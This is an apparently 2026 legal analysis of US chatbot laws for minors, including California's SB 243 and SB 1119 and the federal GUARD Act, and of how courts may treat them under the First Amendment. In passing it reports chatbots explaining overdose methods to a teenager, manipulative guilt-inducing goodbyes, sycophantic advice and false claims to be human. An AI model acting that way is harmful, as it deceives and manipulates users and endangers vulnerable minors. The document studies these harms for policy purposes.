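AI companions don't seem to replace friends for most teenagers. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reports that 80 percent of companion users spent more time with real friends, and that some had applied social skills they practiced with a companion. In the same survey, 34 percent had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. Researchers writing in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health* also saw both risks and potential benefits for emotional development, according to Arizona State University's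 *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026).

The loss from a ban on general assistants would be easier to prove. In Pew's survey, about half of all teenagers said chatbots had been at least somewhat helpful for schoolwork, and only 3 percent said they had been little or no help.

### Which mandates the evidence supports

Proving that a chatbot's reply is dangerous is much easier than proving that access to chatbots is harmful. If a chatbot gives a suicidal 14-year-old instructions for an overdose, the state needs the transcript, evidence that current products still do this, and a rule that covers little else. It doesn't need a study of average loneliness to explain the danger. To justify keeping all minors away from chatbots, the state would have to show that the harm comes from use in general and that a narrower rule against dangerous replies would not prevent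 it.

| Mandate | Best evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on encouraging suicide or explaining methods | Harmful replies to invented teenagers | Tests of current models, with search engines for comparison |
| Ban on a whole subject, such as self-harm | The same replies | A reason to ban the safe and helpful answers too |
| Crisis referrals | Chatbots that missed signs of serious illness | Proof that teenagers use the referrals |
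| Notice that the chatbot is an AI | Characters that said they were human | How many minors believed them |
| Limits on flattery or on prolonging chats | Experiments with adults | Similar results for minors |
| Parental consent or a ban on access | Correlations with distress; secret use | Proof of cause |

Evidence that children request and receive role-play that is obscene as to minors would help support restrictions on it, but under *Ginsberg* that evidence is not essential.

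The evidence on flattery and prolonged chats is stronger than the evidence on access because researchers can vary one feature at a time. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) cites two examples. In experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues, adults who received flattering advice about a quarrel became less willing to repair the relationship. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that companion apps answered more than a third of users' goodbyes with a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty, and that these replies kept adults chatting longer. Under intermediate scrutiny, a court might accept that minors are at least as susceptible as adults. But it might apply strict scrutiny to a rule against guilt-inducing goodbyes and ask for evidence about minors.

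The later RAND survey's figures on secrecy are the most useful for assessing parental consent rules. Of those who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot, 63.3 percent had told nobody, and only 16.4 percent had told a trusted adult. This supports Judge Clay's argument in the Ohio case that parents can't supervise what they don't know about. But a consent rule might also deter some of these teenagers from seeking advice, because they may have asked a chatbot precisely so that no adult would find out.

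The evidence is mixed on whether a law should single out companion apps. Gizmodo's *64% of Teens Say They Use AI Chatbots* reports Pew's finding that 59 percent of teenagers used ChatGPT, far more than any other chatbot. JCOTS concluded that separating companions from other chatbots makes little sense for policy because any chatbot capable of emotional conversation can cause the same harms. A company could cite this to argue that a law limited to companions is underinclusive. The state's best answer is the typing study by Maheux and colleagues, which found more sexual, romantic and violent content on companionship and role-play apps, while children used general assistants mostly as tools.

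Researchers could get better evidence about minors without exposing anyone to a dangerous chatbot. They could switch off one feature, such as memory or late-night alerts, for a random half of a group of teenagers, then compare the two halves' sleep and mood after a few months. Technology companies routinely test product changes this way, so they could run such a trial quickly or may already have relevant data. The results would be directly relevant to a limit on that feature, but they could not show that a state needs to ban the whole product.

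## 2025 and 2026: the chatbot laws, rule by rule

Legislatures have passed chatbot laws without waiting for such trials. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), a survey by a firm that tracks legislation, counts about a dozen states with companion chatbot laws by mid-2026. No court is known to have ruled on whether any of these laws violates the First Amendment, so any forecast of how courts will rule has to start from the laws' exact wording, which differs more than their titles suggest.

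### California's three attempts

California's first chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026, and mostly requires notices and a plan for handling talk of suicide. A stricter 2025 bill, AB 1064, would have kept minors away from any companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of behavior such as encouraging self-harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* (2026), an analysis of a later bill.

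Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064. In his veto message, reproduced in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, he asked for an approach that did not "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether". His worry was justified because a model's replies depend partly on chance, so a developer can almost never promise that the model is incapable of giving a bad one. A court would probably have treated the bill as a ban on access for everyone under 18.

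In 2026 legislators tried again with two parallel bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119. Both built on a ballot measure that Common Sense Media had proposed with OpenAI and then paused. SB 1119 passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, and Newsom signed it on September 10, according to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the bill.

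SB 1119 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026) drops AB 1064's capability test and instead requires operators to take "reasonable measures" to keep a companion chatbot from doing any of 14 listed things with a child. The law also sets default time limits, restricts memory, and requires risk assessments and outside audits. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Most of these duties begin on July 1, 2027.

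SB 1119 also deletes the parts of SB 243 that apply only to known minors. The bill doesn't delay that deletion, so under California's usual rule it takes effect on January 1, 2027. This apparently leaves a six-month gap in which neither law requires operators to remind minors to take breaks or to block sexual images for them.

### SB 243 under two assumptions

SB 243 regulates both what a chatbot says and what its operator says, so it shows how much the legal outcome depends on whether chatbot output is speech. In this table, "protected" means that the company or its users have First Amendment rights in the replies, and "unprotected" means that neither does. The forecasts are for the law as it stands in December 2026.

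| What SB 243 requires | If output is protected | If output is unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| AI notice where users might be misled | Likely valid | Likely valid |
| Protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content | Likely invalid if read literally | Likely valid |
| Crisis referral | Probably valid | Probably valid |
| Published details of the protocol | Likely valid | Likely valid |
| AI notice to every known minor | Likely valid | Likely valid |
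| Break reminder to known minors every three hours | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Measures against sexual images and urging minors to have sex | Mostly valid | Valid |
| Yearly report to the state from July 2027 | Likely valid | Likely valid |
| Notice that companions may not suit some minors | Probably invalid | Probably invalid |

The first AI notice in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) is well drafted. It is required only if a reasonable person "would be misled" into believing that the chatbot is human, so the duty exists only where there is a risk of deception, which is the best justification for *Zauderer* review. The notice for minors has no such condition. An operator whose only character is obviously not human could call this notice pointless, but small children may well need it.

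The suicide clause depends most on whether chatbot output is protected speech. An operator may not let its chatbot talk to anyone, adult or child, unless it has a protocol for "preventing the production of suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The Texas filtering rule covered only content that promoted, glorified or facilitated such acts. California's wording also covers a summary of *Hamlet* and a kind reply to a widow who mentions suicide. Read literally, the clause bans a whole subject, so if output is protected, it would almost certainly fail strict scrutiny.

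California would ask for a narrower reading. The clause requires only a protocol, and the one measure it names is a referral to a crisis line, so the legislature may have meant only to stop chatbots from encouraging suicide. But another section requires operators to report on their protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions", which suggests that the legislature expected a general ban. A federal court can't rewrite a state law, so it may adopt a narrow reading only if the text readily allows one.

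If the First Amendment doesn't protect chatbot output, the state needs only a rational reason for the clause, and preventing suicide is one. An operator could still argue that the clause is vague, but judges are less strict about vagueness when a law doesn't affect speech.

The sexual content clause changes less. One part bars a chatbot from "directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct". Such a statement is close to solicitation, because sex with someone under 18 is generally a crime in California. The other part concerns images and borrows a federal definition that has no exception for works of serious value, so it might reach an illustration in a sex education lesson. If output is protected, a court would probably uphold the clause in general and leave uses like the lesson to as-applied challenges.

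The required statements are the operator's own words, so their analysis is the same in both columns except for the argument from *Riley*. Required words can't be intertwined with protected speech if the conversation isn't protected. This helps California defend the crisis referral but does little for the suitability notice, which is still a judgment rather than a fact. The break reminder is still advice, although California can point out that the law requires it only "by default", so users can presumably turn it off.

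The yearly report is less vulnerable to a constitutional challenge than the risk reports in California's design code because companies must count crisis referrals and describe their procedures, not give an opinion about harm. If a court struck down the suicide clause, the rest of SB 243 would survive because the legislature made its provisions severable.

### Who is covered

An operator could also challenge all of SB 243 through its definition of a companion chatbot. The law covers AI systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". This definition describes what a system can do, much like the Florida definition of social media that the Eleventh Circuit considered content-neutral.

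The exemptions are a bigger constitutional risk because some depend on what a bot says. Bots used only for customer service, productivity or technical help are exempt. But a video game character is exempt only if it can't discuss mental health, self-harm, sexually explicit conduct or anything unrelated to the game. A voice-activated speaker is exempt only if, among other things, its output isn't likely "to elicit emotional responses in the user".

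To apply the game exemption, an official has to consider what the character can discuss. A company would compare this exemption to the ones that led to strict scrutiny of Virginia's social media law. California could answer that the exemption doesn't favor any idea and leaves out only products that can't cause the harm at issue. That explains the motive well, but the Supreme Court held in 2015 that a harmless motive doesn't make a law neutral if its text depends on subject matter. The customer service exemption is safer. In 2022 the Court added that a rule isn't content-based merely because someone has to read the words to apply it.

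SB 243 might survive even if California lost this argument. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a content-based exception to a ban on robocalls but left the ban in place. If a court did the same here, SB 243 would cover game companies, a result that a challenger from that industry is unlikely to want.

SB 1119 uses SB 243's definition and adds exemptions for colleges that offer a chatbot only for education and for employers that offer one only to their workers. These exemptions are easier to defend because they depend on who provides the product and where. Still, it is odd for a law about children to exempt colleges by name and not high schools.

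Other states define covered chatbots differently. MultiState reports that several cover only chatbots that ask emotional or personal questions without being prompted, and that most exempt products whose main purpose isn't companionship. The CHAT Act, a bill in Congress, would similarly cover programs that exist "for the primary purpose of simulating emotional interaction" or friendship, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. A definition based on a product's main purpose burdens less speech because it excludes general assistants, but a company could call it underinclusive because teenagers confide in ChatGPT too. A definition based on the questions a chatbot asks has a more basic problem, since officials would have to read the chatbot's output to know whether the law applies.

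### Bans on access and age checks

The strictest proposal is the GUARD Act, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026). It would bar everyone under 18 from "AI companions", with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it unanimously, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). The committee reported an amended version to the full Senate on May 11, 2026. The House has passed a different bill, the KIDS Act, a broader package on children's online safety.

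The committee's amendment removed the GUARD Act's worst constitutional problem. The original bill would have frozen every chatbot account until its owner proved their age, even if they used it only for spreadsheets. The amended bill applies this rule only to companion chatbots.

But the new definition of a companion may bring back much of the burden. It includes a chatbot that simulates an emotional interaction and "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". ChatGPT might qualify if a boy tells it about his parents' divorce, so a cautious company would check every user's age. The definition also covers chatbots that have a lasting persona and present themselves as a "fictional character", and *Brown* makes that part harder to defend. A court could well conclude that the definition is content-based and apply strict scrutiny.

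The closest ruling in the GUARD Act's favor is the Eleventh Circuit's order on Florida's social media law, in which the court applied intermediate scrutiny. Congress could argue that minors would still have access to every other kind of chatbot and every other medium. The companies' best answer is that Florida's complete ban covered only children under 14, while the GUARD Act would keep out even a 17-year-old whose parents approve.

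SB 1119 is much less strict. An operator can rely on an age bracket supplied by the user's device or app store, so it doesn't have to collect identification itself. An operator that chooses not to determine ages must give every user the children's protections, which could leave adults with a chatbot designed to be suitable for a 10-year-old. SB 1119 also avoids an objection that NetChoice raises against Vermont's design code. *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law* (Sugue, 2026) reports NetChoice's claim that Vermont requires "proportionate" age checks without clearly defining them or protecting companies that choose the wrong method.

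Before SB 1119, an operator in California had special duties only toward a user it "knows is a minor". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that what counts as knowing may depend on the information an operator collects and on the state's separate age-signal law.

### Sexual content, self-harm and treatment

SB 1119's sexual content rule may be narrower than the Constitution requires. It covers "obscene matter" as the California Penal Code defines it, which is the standard for adults, rather than using the state's separate definition of sexual material that is harmful to minors. The rule is therefore very likely valid, but it may not cover some role-play that the state could keep from a 14-year-old under *Ginsberg*.

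The GUARD Act would make it a crime to offer a chatbot knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it "erotically describes to minors" sexually explicit conduct. The bill has no exception for material with serious value, so it could reach a passage from a literary novel. Congress could defend most of the bill's applications under *Ginsberg*, and a company challenging it as overbroad would have to show that the unconstitutional applications are substantial.

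On self-harm, the GUARD Act is the more careful of the two. The original bill punished companies whose chatbots encouraged or promoted suicide. The amended one covers a chatbot that "solicits, induces, or coerces minors to commit suicide", self-injury or violence. It drops "encourages", which the Minnesota Supreme Court struck from a similar law in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel*, and still requires at least recklessness. A court would probably apply strict scrutiny, but the amended rule is close to the narrow kind that could survive it. New Hampshire also used criminal law, adding a rule about chatbots to its child-endangerment statute.

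SB 1119 keeps the word "encouraging" and applies it to self-harm, suicidal ideation, drugs, alcohol and disordered eating. This restricts speech on only one side of each subject, so strict scrutiny is likely. California's best argument is that the rule covers encouragement directed at a particular child, not information or debate. The law also expressly allows age-appropriate information about abuse and other unsafe circumstances. A company would answer that penalties for mere negligence will lead chatbots to avoid these subjects. The part about suicide has the best chance of surviving, and the part about alcohol has the worst because films and songs often encourage drinking.

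SB 1119 also restricts chatbots from "attempting to diagnose or treat" a child's physical, mental or behavioral health, unless the chatbot is designed for that purpose and federally regulated as a medical device. After *Chiles*, California can't defend this simply by calling the words treatment. It could argue that it is restricting unlicensed practice by a machine. But the restriction arguably also covers telling a boy to put ice on a sprained ankle, and withholding that advice wouldn't protect anyone.

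### Notices and crisis protocols

All of the state laws in MultiState's survey require a reminder that the chatbot is AI. New York's companion law, passed in 2025, requires one every three hours for all users, so a company can comply without knowing anyone's age. Washington and Connecticut require one every hour for minors and every three hours for adults. Hourly reminders burden the conversation slightly more, but these notices are still the strongest candidates for *Zauderer* review.

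The GUARD Act's second notice is much harder to defend. Every chatbot would have to say at the start of each conversation, and regularly afterward, that it "does not provide medical, legal, financial, or psychological services" and that users should consult a licensed professional. The first statement may be false for a chatbot designed to give legal help, and the second is advice. *Zauderer* review covers neither false statements nor advice, and *NIFLA* gives companies a good argument against having to repeat both statements in every conversation. Congress could cite health and safety warnings as a precedent, and would have a better case if it required the notice only when a user asks for professional help.

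Every state law in the survey also requires a crisis protocol. Georgia and Washington extend theirs to self-harm related to eating disorders, and Connecticut and Rhode Island extend theirs to threats against other people. Each extension makes false alarms more likely, such as when a boy writes a murder mystery. But requiring a referral is still easier to defend than banning the subject.

Under California's new protocol, an operator that finds a "credible and imminent threat" of self-harm must either notify a linked parent, unless that could seriously endanger the child, or connect the child directly to a crisis line. Lecher reports that operators will have to alert parents, but under the text they can choose the crisis line instead. If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with its chatbot, it must try to notify a parent in any case.

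The closest ruling on notifying parents is a preliminary one from Nebraska. According to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026), the judge blocked the state's age checks and parental consent rule for social media but left in place a dashboard that lets parents monitor a child's posts and messages. California's rule is less intrusive because it applies only in an emergency. A teenager could still argue that the possibility of a notice will stop her from confiding in a chatbot. California also requires companies to warn children with linked accounts about these notices, which is fair to the children but makes them more likely to hold back.

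### Claims to be human or conscious

SB 1119 restricts chatbots from telling a child that they are "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human". The ban on claiming to be human is the easiest part to defend. The claim is false, the child is a customer, and governments have long punished sellers who deceive customers about a product. The GUARD Act would apply a similar rule to all chatbots and all users.

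The rest is harder to defend because it covers a disputed question, whether chatbots have feelings. A chatbot may tell a child that it has no feelings but not that it has them. A court could call that viewpoint discrimination under *Chiles* and apply strict scrutiny. California's best argument is that a seller shouldn't make claims about its product that it can't support, just as a vitamin company shouldn't claim to prevent colds without evidence. Children may also be especially ready to believe a chatbot that says it has feelings.

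A company could reply that the rule interferes with fiction. If a girl asks a chatbot to play a dragon whose egg has been stolen, the dragon will say it is angry. But the text concerns claims about "the companion chatbot", so a court could read it to cover only statements about the software itself. The rule would then not apply to the dragon's lines, and it would have a reasonable chance of surviving a constitutional challenge.

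### Manipulation and emotional dependence

Washington's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, restricts "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors. These include "mimicking romantic partnership or building romantic bonds", as quoted in IAPP's *A View from DC*. SB 1119 has a longer list with similar aims. These restrictions vary more than any other part of the laws in how well they would hold up in court.

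The restrictions on asking for money are the easiest to defend constitutionally. Both states cover requests for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". Such a request proposes a transaction, so a court would probably treat it as commercial speech and apply the *Central Hudson* test. A company could argue that the request is part of a story, but the user would still be spending real money.

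California also restricts chatbots from encouraging a child to hide their use or get around parental controls, and from discouraging a child from telling "a qualified professional or appropriate adult" about health or safety concerns. These rules depend on content, so strict scrutiny probably applies. But they are narrow, and in *Ginsberg* the Supreme Court recognized the state's interest in supporting parents. A challenger would ask which adults are "appropriate". It should be legally safe for a chatbot to suggest that a pregnant girl who is afraid of her father tell a nurse first, but a company might not want to risk a jury trial over it.

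The romance rule is a closer case. California's rule covers "expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child". This goes well beyond obscenity, and the Court in *Brown* refused to create new categories of speech that states may keep from minors. The state can reply that a companion chatbot, unlike a romance novel, directs its affection at a particular child. The obvious evidence is the messages in which a chatbot told Sewell Setzer it loved him. The hard cases again involve fiction. Suppose a girl rehearsing the part of Sandy in *Grease* asks a chatbot to read Danny's lines. It isn't clear whether the law would treat Danny's interest in Sandy as romantic interest in the girl.

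The rules on reliance and flattery are the weakest. SB 1119 restricts "encouraging reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support", which might include "I'm here if you want to talk". It also restricts praise "that is disproportionate to the context". Under an earlier version of AB 2023, the test was instead whether flattery was likely to impair the user's autonomy or choices. That test addressed the harm more directly, but a company would have had to predict the effect on each child. Both tests for flattery resemble the "materially detrimental" standard that the Ninth Circuit found too vague in California's design code.

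California's best defense is that the law requires only reasonable measures, so one gushing reply doesn't violate it. A company could show that it had tested its model for flattery and retrained it. This standard makes liability less harsh, but a company still can't tell from it how much praise the law allows.

### Default settings and risk assessments

SB 1119 also sets defaults that only a parent can change. They turn off push notifications and most memory between conversations, and limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day across all of an operator's companion chatbots. The limits apply regardless of topic, which should help California get intermediate scrutiny.

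If no parent links an account, the default time limits "shall not be changed", so a 17-year-old whose parents never link one has a hard limit of two hours a day. SB 243's broad definition probably covers ChatGPT, so the time she spends using it for a history essay would count. Davila left a one-hour default for social media feeds in place, but he had found that the feeds weren't expressive. California can argue that parents decide and that libraries and search engines remain open. Her best answer is that she can't remove the limit herself.

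The notification rule is also vulnerable to challenge. A trial judge preliminarily blocked California's narrower limit on social media notifications because it didn't cover other companies' messages. SB 1119 has the same gap, and it turns off companion notifications at all hours. The memory rule is easier to defend, particularly because children 16 and older may continue stored conversations if the company doesn't use them to build a lasting profile.

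The risk assessment is more vulnerable than any of these settings because a precedent that binds federal trial judges in California weighs against it. Before releasing a new companion chatbot, an operator must evaluate whether it could cause children physical, financial or severe psychological harm, and then reduce the risks. The state's design code required similar reports, and that requirement remains blocked because it made businesses give opinions about harm.

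California applied a lesson from that case in SB 1119, which measures psychological harm by its effect on "a reasonable child", so a company isn't liable because of one unusually sensitive user. The state can also argue that it is asking for test results about the company's own product, not opinions about other people's posts. That difference matters, but deciding whether a reply could cause severe emotional harm still requires a judgment about what the reply says. A ruling that a chatbot's output isn't speech wouldn't solve this problem, because people write the assessment.

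### Why the courts have said so little

SB 243 has been in force for 11 months without a known ruling on its constitutionality, perhaps partly because it lets injured people sue for at least $1,000 per violation but doesn't name a state official to enforce it. A federal court can order officials not to enforce a law, but as the Arkansas case showed, such an order doesn't stop private suits. A company may therefore have to wait until a user sues and then raise the First Amendment as a defense. An earlier challenge might still be possible, because California prosecutors can sometimes enforce other statutes through the state's unfair competition law. SB 1119 lets prosecutors sue directly, which gives a challenger an obvious defendant.

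Federal law is unlikely to preempt, or override, these state laws, so courts will probably still have to decide the First Amendment question. MultiState reports that the Trump administration asked Congress not to displace state "child safety protection" laws as part of a national AI framework. The amended GUARD Act would also preserve any state law at least as protective as its own rules.

The closest ruling so far concerns images. In an early ruling, a federal judge refused xAI's request to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology. He found that the balance of equities "weighs heavily in favor of the state", according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) objects that he also counted xAI's delay of almost three months in suing against the company. The ruling has little bearing on ordinary conversation, but companies that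 oppose the Washington and Oregon laws, both due to take effect on January 1, have a reason to sue soon.

A trade association or a small developer is more likely to sue than a large developer. A privacy lawyer explains in *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children's Online Safety Bills Into Law* (Parsons, 2026) that companies spending money on safety generally prefer competitors to face the same requirements. The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition against AB 2023 because of its compliance burdens, and a group representing startups complained of disproportionate costs. SB 1119 later postponed its audits until 2032 for operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, but it didn't exempt them from the 14 restrictions on what a chatbot may say.
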